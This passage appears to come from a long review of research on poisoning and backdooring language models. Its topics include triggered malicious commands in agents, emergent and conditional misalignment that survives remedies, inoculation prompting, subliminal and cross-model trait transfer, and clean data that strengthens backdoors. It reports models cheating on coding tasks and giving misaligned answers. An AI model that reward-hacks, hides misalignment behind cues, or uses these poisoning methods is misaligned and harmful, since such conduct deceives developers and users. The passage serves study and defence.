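Suppose a company downloads a base model, meaning one that has had only pretraining, and tests it before building an agent. Even if the company knows the natural trigger, whether it notices the poisoning could depend on which training run produced the model. In the three runs, 1.3%, about 4% and 85.0% of triggered prompts produced a malicious command at least once in 32 attempts, an average of 30.2%. After SFT, the lowest figure among the three runs was 83.8%.

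Standard tests of general ability don't reveal the poisoning either. The poisoned base models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. A clean result on a base model is therefore weak evidence about an agent built from it. The company should repeat the test after SFT, when the model can act on what it has learned. Testing the base model might also reveal more if the company first showed it several worked examples of requests and commands, though Hu's team didn't try this.

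### How far the 92% figure reaches

The 92.7% figure applies only to the natural trigger and an attacker who gets 32 attempts at each prompt. The result also depended heavily on how the poison was written. A second kind of poisoned document reached only 3.2% with the same trigger.

At 0.1% of the data, the poison amounted to roughly half a million documents, about 2,000 times as many as in the 250-document experiment. Hu's team also tried 250 documents in five runs across the three model sizes, and the final success rate was zero in every run. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the 4-billion-weight model produced the planted command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single run. Harder behaviours evidently need more documents than the 250 used to plant gibberish.

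Success with the natural trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but the trend rests on three small models, and the team's runs at lower doses don't follow it. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the final success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. These were single runs, and results varied widely between runs even at the full dose, so the middle figure may be a fluke. Little is known about how model size affects success when the number of poisoned documents is fixed.

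Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with a milder behaviour. They planted a preference for one company over a rival in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. After pretraining, the effect was about equally strong at every size. After clean SFT on chat and safety data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while those with 709 million weights or more kept less than 15%. The SFT data would have given the models much practice at answering questions, which is where the preference appears, whereas Hu's agents had no clean training that dealt with the trigger. This difference may explain the opposite trends, but no experiment has yet compared the two behaviours in the same models.

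## Clean-up that hides misalignment instead of removing it

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the behaviour to plant and usually a trigger for it. Emergent misalignment can arise without anyone choosing either. A developer fine-tunes a model on one narrow kind of bad example, and the model starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Some simple remedies make the bad behaviour disappear from ordinary tests, but the model still shows some of it when a prompt contains a cue that nobody designed as a trigger.

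### From insecure code to bad answers about everything

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 after fine-tuning models on 6,000 requests for Python code, adapted from Anthropic's sleeper agent data. Every answer in the training data contained a security hole and no warning about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to code. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompt looked like a coding task. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a Qwen coding model with 32 billion weights.

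Betley's team also trained some models on secure code, and others on the same insecure code but with the user requesting it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Neither group became broadly misaligned in their tests, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause broad misalignment. The team suggested that it mattered whether the answer could be explained without bad intentions.

A developer could plausibly cause this by accident, for instance by buying unchecked code, but the evidence on natural data is mixed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 insecure functions that people had written for real projects. The model became misaligned only when the training had also made it noticeably incoherent. Accidents look more likely in reinforcement learning, where Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues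 at Anthropic found broad misalignment in models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks in a realistic training pipeline.

In most of these studies, another language model judges which answers are misaligned, and its instructions affect the results. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a judge with information about what the fine-tuning data contained, which excluded many answers that would have counted as misaligned under the original instructions. Comparisons between two conditions under the same judge are more reliable than the percentages themselves.

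### A change of character

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning changes the character the model adopts. A model pretrained on web text can write as many characters, including villains and people who give terrible advice as a joke. Some of these characters are more likely to provide insecure code than a conscientious assistant is. Strengthening one of them therefore makes all 6,000 bad answers more probable at once, as a general slant did in the Alpaca experiments, and it also strengthens the character's other habits.

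Wang and colleagues looked for such a character using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on nine sets of bad code or bad advice, and ranked 2.1 million features by how much more active they had become. One feature that had become much more active responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts telling a chatbot to play somebody without rules. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

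The team also added the feature to the original model, without fine-tuning, and measured the loss on each dataset. The loss fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Training on bad advice can therefore reduce the loss just by strengthening this feature.

Later work on other models supports the account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four open-weight models, and strengthening single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million pretraining documents for the origin of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. These findings don't explain why a model doesn't learn only to write bad code. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment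 Is Hard*, trained the narrow version by adding a penalty for changing anything else, but the general version reached a lower loss and was more robust to perturbation.

### Mixing in benign data

Most bad examples reach a model mixed with many good ones. Dubiński and colleagues tested the effects of this mixing and two other remedies, questioning models both with and without a cue from the bad data. They call misalignment that appears only with such a cue "conditional misalignment".

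One dataset had 6,000 recipes, in which every fish or seafood dish contained something poisonous and every other dish was safe. In different versions, 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were harmful. Models were tested on eight open-ended questions from the original study and on a version of each that mentioned the sea. For example, a model might be asked how to make a quick buck, and then how to make one in the maritime industry.

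After training on the 20% version, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 4.3% of the maritime money questions. The rate was 8.7% for a question from a user bored on a fishing trip and 1.4% for one about a seafood dinner party with historical figures. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions of these three questions. It did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, so that test did not reveal the misalignment either.

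The team sampled only 100 answers to each question, so 1.4% is one or two answers from a model. The three questions are also a selection from the paper's eight. The separation was less clean in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were harmful.

The second mixing experiment, which combined Betley's insecure code with ordinary, helpful chat, gave much larger effects. The cue was a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) that told the model to fill in a template and return its answer as a Python string. The questions still had nothing to do with programming. The table gives the share of misaligned answers, averaged over the eight questions and three training runs for each mix.

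| Model | No cue, every mix up to 90% insecure code | Coding cue, 20% insecure code | Coding cue, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Making benign chat a tenth of the fine-tuning data was enough to make GPT-4o look almost harmless on standard questions. But when prompts included a coding cue, cutting insecure code from 90% of the data to 20% lowered the rate of misaligned answers by less than three percentage points, and some misalignment appeared even at 5%. Other coding-related prompts also triggered it, including a note that the user was a Python programmer.

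The chat examples contain no code templates, which probably explains the difference. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad examples lowers the loss in two ways, by shifting the model's behaviour everywhere and by tying a shift to features of those examples. Training on benign chat works against the general shift, which would make the model worse at chat, but provides almost no training signal to undo the shift tied to those features.

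Misalignment may become tied to a trigger even when the training data has no good examples to contrast with the bad ones. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* describes models from three families that were trained only on harmful examples with triggers, and their misalignment still appeared mostly when the trigger was present.

The average over eight questions also hides an odd result on one of them. On the question that offered GPT-4o one wish, misalignment under the cue peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell as the share rose further. The team trained six models at each of three mixes to check this, and chance doesn't seem to explain it. A developer who tests with only one or two questions could easily conclude that a dataset with more insecure code is safer.

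The result extends beyond OpenAI's models and beyond code. In DeepSeek-V3.1, mixing produced conditional misalignment whether the harmful data was insecure code or bad security advice. For the advice, the cue was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner, which many innocent users might make. Mixing can even strengthen a trait, as it did in some of Clarke and colleagues' dilution experiments.

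### Benign training afterwards

A developer who discovers the problem late can fine-tune the finished model on good examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful chat, with a separate run for each amount.

Training on more chat examples reduced misalignment with and without the coding cue, but some misaligned answers remained under the cue at all three dataset sizes. After 10,000 examples, 0.41% of answers with the cue were misaligned. Without the cue, the rate was about 0.1% in one model that the paper examines closely, and elsewhere the paper reports that the rate with the cue is ten times the rate without it. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same cue, so the cue alone doesn't cause them.

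The 0.41% rate amounts to about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400, from three models answering eight questions 100 times each. In the model that the paper examines, the misaligned answers came from only two of the eight questions. Ten answers are weak evidence for a lasting hidden fault. The repetitions of the experiment are stronger evidence. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern, DeepSeek even after about 43,000 benign examples. A run that took its benign data from Alpaca's instructions showed it too.

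After later training, the model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under this cue, compared with 25.0% for GPT-4o trained on a mix with 90% insecure code. By that comparison, later training removed more than 98% of the effect. The comparison is rough, because the model here had started from pure insecure code with different training settings. Still, it fits Souly and colleagues' finding that clean data weakens a backdoor far more when it comes after the poisoned data than when it is mixed in. "Hiding" fairly describes what mixing did to GPT-4o, but it understates what later training did, at least in this experiment.

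Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid's team at Anthropic gave safety training on chat-like prompts to models that had learned to cheat. Misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the models worked as agents. The training seems to have corrected behaviour mainly in chat, while the misbehaviour had come from programming tasks, which are much closer to agent work.

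### The finding that a little benign data is enough

Wang and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result in 2025. They started with GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 insecure code examples and trained it on secure code for 35 updates of four examples each. Misaligned answers dropped to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous case. The same amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5%. In their abstract, they write that a few hundred benign samples restore alignment.

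Their main test used 44 of Betley's questions, on topics such as health, money and power, without any coding format or other cues from the training data. A wider set of 179 prompts did check whether the model still wrote vulnerable code, but that is the behaviour in the training data itself, and it doesn't show how the model would answer a question about, say, a bad marriage inside a Python template. The 0.1% is therefore comparable with Dubiński's rate without the cue, and the two studies don't contradict each other.

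Wang's results also show signs that some misalignment remained. The model retrained on health advice kept writing insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Its toxic persona feature was less active than before retraining, but still more active than in the original GPT-4o. Some kinds of bad behaviour hadn't fully returned to normal levels after 180 updates. Wang's team suggests that training in a different domain mainly suppresses the spread of the misalignment, while training in the same domain goes further towards reversing it.

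If that is right, secure code may be a better remedy than chat, because it teaches the model good behaviour in the setting where the bad behaviour might survive. Neither study retrained a model on secure code and then asked it ordinary questions with a coding cue. Until someone runs that test, a developer who knows which data was bad has reason to choose corrective examples of the same kind, but little reason to assume that 140 will be enough.

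Wang's mixing experiments also support Dubiński's. Wang's team found no misalignment on their standard questions until 75% of the code was insecure, or 25% of the health advice was wrong. But the toxic persona feature had already risen substantially at 5% bad data, the same share at which Dubiński's coding cue brought out misaligned answers.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation builds on Betley's teaching control, in which an innocent reason for the bad answers prevented the damage. A developer can add such a reason through an inoculation prompt, an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training. The developer then removes the prompt, hoping that the behaviour will disappear too. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code under a system prompt telling them they were malicious, and found that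 the finished models rarely misbehaved without that prompt. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method in parallel, in a paper with the same main title.

Wichers and colleagues sketch why it should work. Training pushes a trait towards some level T* that the data rewards, whatever the prompt. Suppose the model shows the trait at level T_s when the inoculation prompt is present, and a fraction k of any change carries over to prompts without it. In a simplified version of their model, the trait then rises in ordinary use by about

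k(T* − T_s).

For example, if 90% of answers in the cookery website's data include nutmeg, the model includes it in 2% by itself, and k (the share of the gap that carries over to everyday use) is 0.5, ordinary fine-tuning has an 88-point gap to close and nutmeg rises by 44 points in everyday use. If the training prompts ask for nutmeg and the model already complies 85% of the time, it has only a 5-point gap left to learn, and nutmeg rises by 2.5 points in everyday use.

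The model may instead learn the bad behaviour in full and tie it to the prompt. Both accounts predict good behaviour once the prompt is gone. Riché and nielsrolf (2026), in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, compared seven set-ups and argue that part of inoculation's apparent success comes from testing models on prompts unlike the ones they trained with. When they corrected for this, both useful and unwanted traits from the training carried over more.

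Dubiński and colleagues tested for the behaviour under other prompts. Their GPT-4.1 models, inoculated with Tan's prompt, behaved well with no system prompt but gave misaligned answers when the system prompt called them honest or truth-seeking. Those system prompts did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code. Tan's team had already found that a prompt saying the model wrote secure code could bring the misalignment back.

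In the clearest case, researchers deliberately planted a backdoor by placing 90 harmless-looking answers that matched Hitler's biography, all with the same formatting instruction, among 3,000 benign examples. GPT-4.1 trained without inoculation gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the formatting was present. The team then trained ten models with an inoculation prompt, a system prompt about playing unexpected characters. With the formatting but no system prompt, seven of these models gave the name in at most 1% of answers. Restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%.

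In models trained without inoculation, that prompt reduced how often the name appeared from 31% to zero, so it doesn't bring out the name by itself. Inoculation training made the prompt switch the persona on instead. A prompt with the opposite meaning, forbidding unexpected characters, often switched it on too. But a second inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the twentieth century, suppressed the name completely in ordinary use, and only fairly close paraphrases of the prompt brought it back. Two inoculation prompts are too few to tell what makes the difference.

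Betley's teaching control had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 models trained on that dataset ordinary questions, each wrapped in a note about preparing class materials. On average, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with almost none without the note. For GPT-4o, the rate with the note was only 0.3%.

Most of these tests used answers that another model had written. Inoculation worked better when the model trained on its own answers, as models do in reinforcement learning. The team trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that asked for them. When tested with the same prompt after training, it gave misaligned answers to the open questions 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on a Qwen model's. The model trained on its own answers gave no misaligned answers under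 a similar-sounding harmless prompt or one with the opposite meaning. In a related test, Qwen3-32B didn't benefit from training on its own answers.

DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the inoculation prompt was 18.4% in an experiment without reasoning and 3.1% when the training examples included the reasoning behind each wrong answer. With examples from the same source but the reasoning removed, the rate was 6.3%, so the reasoning accounts for only part of the drop. It presumably helped by making the innocent explanation explicit every time.

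These two findings may explain why Anthropic has had more success. MacDiarmid's team report that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in their reinforcement learning, where models learn from their own attempts and reason throughout. Anthropic has begun using inoculation to train Claude. But the team tested the models without the inoculation prompt, the condition in which inoculation looks best. The prompt's wording also matters. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* found that with realistic examples of cheating, only prompts close to the one used to generate the data prevented misalignment.

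### Whether the remedies are still worth using

A developer might reply that a model which misbehaves only under odd prompts is better than one that misbehaves everywhere. Dubiński and colleagues largely agree, and point out that the remedies often lower the rate under the cue as well. How much a remedy helps depends on how often users supply the cue. If a share q of requests contains it, and the misalignment rates are c with the cue and s without, the overall rate is

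qc + (1 − q)s.

For GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code, c is 22.3% and s is at most 0.4%. If one request in a hundred resembles the bad data, the overall rate is about 0.6%, well below the 20% in Betley's original experiment. If half do, as might happen in a programming tool, the rate is about 11%. Real rates would probably be lower in both cases, because the test questions tend to elicit misalignment.

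This calculation assumes that the developer releases the model either way. A model that gives appalling answers to a fifth of open questions would probably fail in its first week of testing, and the developer would then check the data. After mixing, the same model passes the standard questions, so the developer may release it with the fault intact. The remedies are therefore most useful to a developer who already knows about the bad data and keeps testing with prompts that resemble it. A developer who doesn't know the data is bad has to search for an unknown cue, as auditors of deliberate backdoors do.

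## Training data that carries a trait without showing it

A developer who wants to delete bad training examples has to recognise them first. With insecure code or poisonous recipes, the fault is in the text, where a reader can find it. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs don't show the trait, so a developer can't identify the examples to delete by reading them.

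### A preference passed on through numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026. In the main experiment, they used a system prompt to tell a teacher model to love owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that visibly referred to owls and fine-tuned a student, the same model without the prompt, on the rest. The student also developed a preference for owls, although it was trained only on numbers.

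*Nature* published its version after several groups had repeated the experiment. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud's team found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, and also found it in Qwen2.5 7B. Students of a teacher that preferred cats sometimes answered with cat puns, so the preference was more than a habit of saying one word. The effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers, but it almost disappeared when a Qwen model was trained on numbers that GPT-4o had written.

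Researchers can easily see small effects of this kind where there are none. *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* points out that fine-tuning on almost any data changes how a model answers a question like "What is your favourite tree?" Researchers may also be tempted to report only the traits that appeared to transfer. They therefore need to compare the student with one trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher.

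### Why teacher and student must start from the same weights

Cloud's team also gave a mathematical reason to expect the effect. Suppose teacher and student begin with identical weights, and training gives the teacher its trait by shifting those weights by a small amount d. For simplicity, treat the model's output on a prompt as a single number, and let J be the list of how fast that number rises as each weight increases. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by J · d. An update that reduces the squared difference shifts the student's weights by

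s = h (J · d) J,

where h is the step size. The dot product of the student's shift with the teacher's is

s · d = h (J · d)².

A square is never negative, so the student can't move against the teacher's shift and will usually move partly along it. If the teacher's shift lowered the loss used to train a love of owls, the student's shift also lowers it a little. The derivation doesn't depend on what the prompt is about, which is why training on lists of numbers can pass on the trait.

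In an example with two weights, let d = (0.2, 0.1), J = (1, 3) and h = 0.1. The teacher's output is 0.5 higher than the student's, so training shifts the student's weights by (0.05, 0.15). The dot product of this shift with d is 0.025. If the student had started from different weights, where its J was (−2, 1), the same gap of 0.5 would shift its weights by (−0.1, 0.05). The dot product would then be −0.015, meaning that the student moves away from the trait even as its output moves closer to the teacher's.

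The result guarantees the direction in which the student moves but not how far, and it applies to small training steps on the teacher's complete output. In practice, students train only on the tokens the teacher sampled. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* describes the effect as unsurprising when the student trains on the teacher's full probabilities, but surprising when it trains on sampled text. The paper traces the signal to the few positions where teachers with different preferences would have produced different tokens.

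In the owl experiment, the teacher's trait came from a prompt rather than a change in its weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" has much the same effect as adding a single vector to the model's activations, and that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers teaches the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference reached the student. When they undid the corresponding change in a trained student, more than half of the preference disappeared.

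Their account also predicts which traits will pass. The team tested 16 animals in each of three models. In Qwen2.5 7B, adding the vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs to the original model's activations never made it prefer that animal, and none of those four preferences passed through the numbers either. Vectors from one model were poor predictors of text written by another, which is consistent with traits failing to pass between different models.

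The training method matters too, though it is unclear how much. Blank's team got subliminal learning only with LoRA adapters, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the adapter produces the effect. Clarke and colleagues found that full fine-tuning could also pass on a trait, but the student lost it in later epochs in 6 of 9 runs, compared with none of 9 similar adapter runs. The two sets of runs used different learning rates, so the adapter may not explain the difference. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so we can't tell whether the original GPT results depended on an adapter.

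### A liking that crosses between models

*Phantom Transfer* shows that at least some traits can pass between different models, so a developer cannot rule them out by training on another company's outputs. Its teacher models, Gemma 3 12B and GPT-4.1, were told to feel warmly about Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, and gave brief answers to the Alpaca instructions. The team then deleted every answer in which a keyword search or a language model found any sign of the subject. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise.

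The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma 3 12B and OLMo 2 13B on this data and asked each to name its favourite leader, religion and so on, in 50 wordings. The preference transferred in nearly every combination of teacher, student and subject. The exception was GPT-4.1 as a teacher of love for Stalin, possibly because it wouldn't adopt that persona. Students of an ordinary teacher scored close to zero. The strength of the effect varied a lot, with no obvious pattern. With Gemma 3 as teacher, Qwen3 14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism 12%, but Gemma 4 12B named Reagan 6% of the time and Catholicism 38%.

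The defences the team tried had removed older kinds of poison almost perfectly. On this data, no filter in the main tests caught more than 6% of the poisoned answers, about the same share as they wrongly flagged in clean data. The table gives the share of answers that named the planted subject after three treatments of the Gemma 3 data. The informed filter used a language model that the team had told exactly how the attack worked and what its subject was. In the rewriting treatment, another model paraphrased every answer.

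| Student and subject | 10% removed at random | Informed filter | Every answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
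| GPT-4.1 mini, United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

*Phantom Transfer* calls the reductions marginal, which is fair for the filter but understates the effect of rewriting. The filter lowered the average of the eight figures from 58% to 51%. Rewriting lowered it to 36%, and took GPT-4.1 mini's answers about Reagan from 78% to 24%. With 50 questions per figure, the sampling error is about 14 percentage points either way, so the apparent increase for the United Kingdom could be chance, but the fall for Reagan is too large to be. Rewriting weakens the trait without removing it, and a version of the attack with a trigger survived the same treatments.

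How the trait passes between different models isn't known, and the theorem about shared weights can't explain it. The team suggests that all large models learn similar associations between subjects and ways of writing, so a warm feeling about the United Kingdom leaves traces in word choice that any model can pick up. This fits the finding that the trait transferred more strongly through prompts that allow many different answers, since these give a writer more choices. However, when the team generated data by adding a vector for the subject to the teacher's activations, the answers openly praised the subject but transferred the liking less well than the filtered ones. The team found this confusing, and Blank's account doesn't explain it.

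*Phantom Transfer* also contradicts Souly's finding that the number of poisoned examples decides the outcome. In its experiments, 2,000 poisoned answers mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000, so the percentage decided the outcome. The results probably differ because Souly's poison had a trigger that the clean documents didn't contain. The liking for Reagan planted in *Phantom Transfer* had no trigger, so it competed with every clean answer in the dataset. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* likewise found that, in number-list experiments without a trigger, taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly stopped the transfer.

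### Clean data that brings a backdoor out

In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues reported that clean data can strengthen hidden poison, although one would expect it to weaken the poison or leave it unchanged. They call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

The teacher model was Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer only in German. It wrote 5,000 number lists in response to prompts in which the user gave a particular first name, the trigger. The lists contained no words. A student model trained only on these lists never answered in German, even when a user gave that name. The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 that the teacher model had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on this mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when the name was present and never when it was absent.

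Longer training doesn't explain this. When the team trained the student on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many updates as they had used for the largest mixture, it still never answered in German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones produced German at most 4.0% of the time. The team also kept the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the share that was poisoned. The rate of German answers was zero with no poisoned lists, peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and was zero when all were. The effect vanished in all nine settings where the team removed the names from the prompts.

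Gemma 3 4B showed the same pattern, going from 0% to 98.7% with the largest amount of clean data. But it could learn the backdoor without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned lists. Clean data is therefore needed only for intermediate amounts of poisoned data. Qwen3-8B needed at least roughly 500 poisoned lists to learn the backdoor, no matter how many clean lists were added.

These experiments rely on subliminal learning, but two others don't. The first used names of American birds from an 1838 book. The poisoned examples gave names that have since gone out of use, and the clean ones gave names still in use. Earlier work had found that training on the obsolete names could make a model answer as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Qwen3-8B trained on 600 poisoned examples alone gave such answers 8.1% of the time when the trigger was present. Adding 20,000 clean examples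 raised the rate to 71.9%. The team considers the language model that judged the answers lenient, so the increase is more reliable than either rate.

The second experiment is closer to something a developer might do. In each poisoned example, an assistant is told in an inoculation prompt to do whatever passes the grading, and it cheats to pass. The clean examples were the model's own honest answers to similar tasks, under an ordinary prompt. Every training set had 970 examples, so every run had the same number of updates.

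| Training data | Misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.3% |
| All poisoned | 6.7% |
| 20% poisoned, 80% clean | 15.7% |

Under the ordinary prompt, the mixed model gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time, no more than usual. The team measured every run, including the all-poisoned ones, at its worst point during training, which raises the figures somewhat. The effect is much smaller than for German or bird names, but it is the most troubling of the three because the developer would have added both the prompt and the honest examples as precautions.

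The clean data has to resemble the poison. The misalignment rate was 9.7% when the team replaced the honest answers with Alpaca's general instructions, and 6.0% when it used school mathematics instead. In the German experiment, the model produced no German when all the clean lists were replaced with Alpaca. This pattern does not hold for every kind of poison. Risky financial advice made the model misaligned without any clean data, and adding clean data mainly confined the misbehaviour to prompts with the trigger, as mixing did in Dubiński's experiments.

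### Dividing the credit between task and trigger

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. Each poisoned example has two features that always appear together, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name). The student learns a weight a for the task and a weight b for the trigger, and any pair with a + b = 1 reproduces the trait on the poisoned examples. Ordinary conversation doesn't involve number lists, so only b affects what a user sees.

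Training also keeps the student close to the original model, so credit has a cost. The task is a prominent feature that shapes the entire prompt and reply, and a small change in the weights is enough to tie a trait to it. The name is a single word, and tying the same amount of trait to it takes a larger change. Suppose the costs are a² for the task and 9b² for the trigger. With P poisoned and C clean examples, the student minimises

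P(1 − a − b)² + Ca² + a² + 9b².

The first term is the error on poisoned examples, which show the trait. The second is the error on clean examples, which include the task but neither the trigger nor the trait, so attributing the trait to the task counts as an error.

If there is plenty of poisoned data and no clean data, the first term forces a + b to be almost 1. The optimal split is a = 9b, so a is about 0.9 and b about 0.1. The student has learned to associate the trait almost entirely with number lists, and it behaves normally in conversation.

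Eighty clean examples add 80a² to the total penalty, raising the coefficient on a² from 1 to 81 and leaving the one on b² at 9. The total is now smallest when b = 9a, so a is about 0.1 and b about 0.9. The student gets the same poison as before, but it now learns to associate the trait mostly with the name, so the backdoor works.

Solving for b in general gives

b = 1 / (1 + 9/P + 9/(1 + C)),

which is the paper's own formula with penalties of 1 and 9 and clean examples that match the poisoned task exactly. With very large P, it gives 0.1 for C = 0 and 0.9 for C = 80, in agreement with the calculation above. It also shows why a minimum of poison is necessary. With only 3 poisoned examples, b can't exceed 0.25 however much clean data there is.

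The rise and fall at a fixed dataset size comes out of the same formula. For 100 examples:

| Poisoned | Clean | Credit to the trigger (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 95 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.74 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.10 |

The students' activations support this account. The team measured how far the activations of two students had shifted from the original model's in the direction that the German instruction produces. The student trained only on poison had shifted slightly on every prompt, by 100 units with the name and 51 without it, which was too little to make it write any German. The student trained on the mixture had shifted by 600 units with the name and hardly at all without it.

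The regression model gets the general shape right but not all the details. For well-matched clean data, it predicts a peak at 50% poison, but the measured peak in Qwen3-8B was at 30%, although its position varied between repetitions. It can't explain how 50,000 poisoned lists alone taught Gemma the backdoor. It also predicts that more of both kinds of data always helps. In a related experiment with a misaligned teacher, however, the rate was 70% with about 4,700 poisoned and 95,000 clean examples, and only 26% with 150,000 of each. Clarke's team treats the regression as a hypothesis. They tested only two small language models, mostly with LoRA, and a digit classifier, which showed the same effect. It is not yet known whether larger language models behave similarly.

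### Two harmless datasets that are harmful together

Suppose the cookery website buys 5,000 answers from a supplier. To test them, the staff fine-tune a trial copy of their model on these answers alone and ask it about copper pans, which is the correct trigger. The trial model never recommends nutmeg, so they add the answers to 100,000 clean ones of their own and fine-tune the model on the combined set. The finished model recommends nutmeg to most people who mention copper pans.

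Testing a dataset by itself therefore gives weak evidence of how it will affect a model trained on a mixture. The staff need to test a model trained on the full mixture, and repeat the test whenever they change the mixture, even if they only add clean data. The test still requires a prompt that contains the trigger, since the German backdoor never appeared without it.

Dilution of this kind could happen by accident. Developers sometimes train one student model on the outputs of several specialist models, such as one for medicine and one for law. If the medical specialist has an unwanted trait, Clarke and colleagues suggest, its outputs could act as the poison, with medicine as the trigger and the other specialists' outputs as the clean data. The student might then show the trait only on medical questions. They propose removing templates and tags that identify the source of each example before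 mixing the data, so that the student has fewer cues to associate with a trait. Nobody has tested this, and it wouldn't help when the subject itself, such as medicine, is the trigger.

The regression also leaves it unclear which examples are responsible for the backdoor. The backdoor disappears if the staff delete the poisoned examples and retrain, but it also disappears if they delete the clean examples instead, in which case b drops from 0.9 to 0.1. A method that scores examples by the effect of removing them could therefore attribute the backdoor to either group.

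### Tracing a trait back to its documents

Training data attribution means finding the training examples that shaped a given behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, distinguishes between methods that look for text the model has copied and methods that use gradients to estimate each example's influence. Looking for copied text doesn't work when the trait never appears in the text. Gradient methods can reuse the approximation for how a clean update changes a backdoor, by taking the dot product of the behaviour's gradient and each document's gradient. Documents with a large positive dot product are suspected sources of the behaviour.

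Influence estimates can detect effects of training data that no reader would see. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models on purely random numbers, with no teacher model. They could change a model's stated favourite animal by using influence estimates to choose which numbers counted in training. But the influential numbers differed between models, and even between training runs that followed the same recipe. An influence score therefore depends on the model and the training run as well as the document.

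Deleting influential documents from the training data has often worked poorly as a way to remove a trait. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo-3 7B on a general instruction dataset and tried to remove several broad behaviours by deleting the documents that four families of attribution methods identified as influential. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that this often did worse than deleting documents at random, except when the behaviour was refusing requests. If thousands of documents each push the model slightly towards a trait, the model can still learn it from the rest after the most influential 5% or 10% are deleted.

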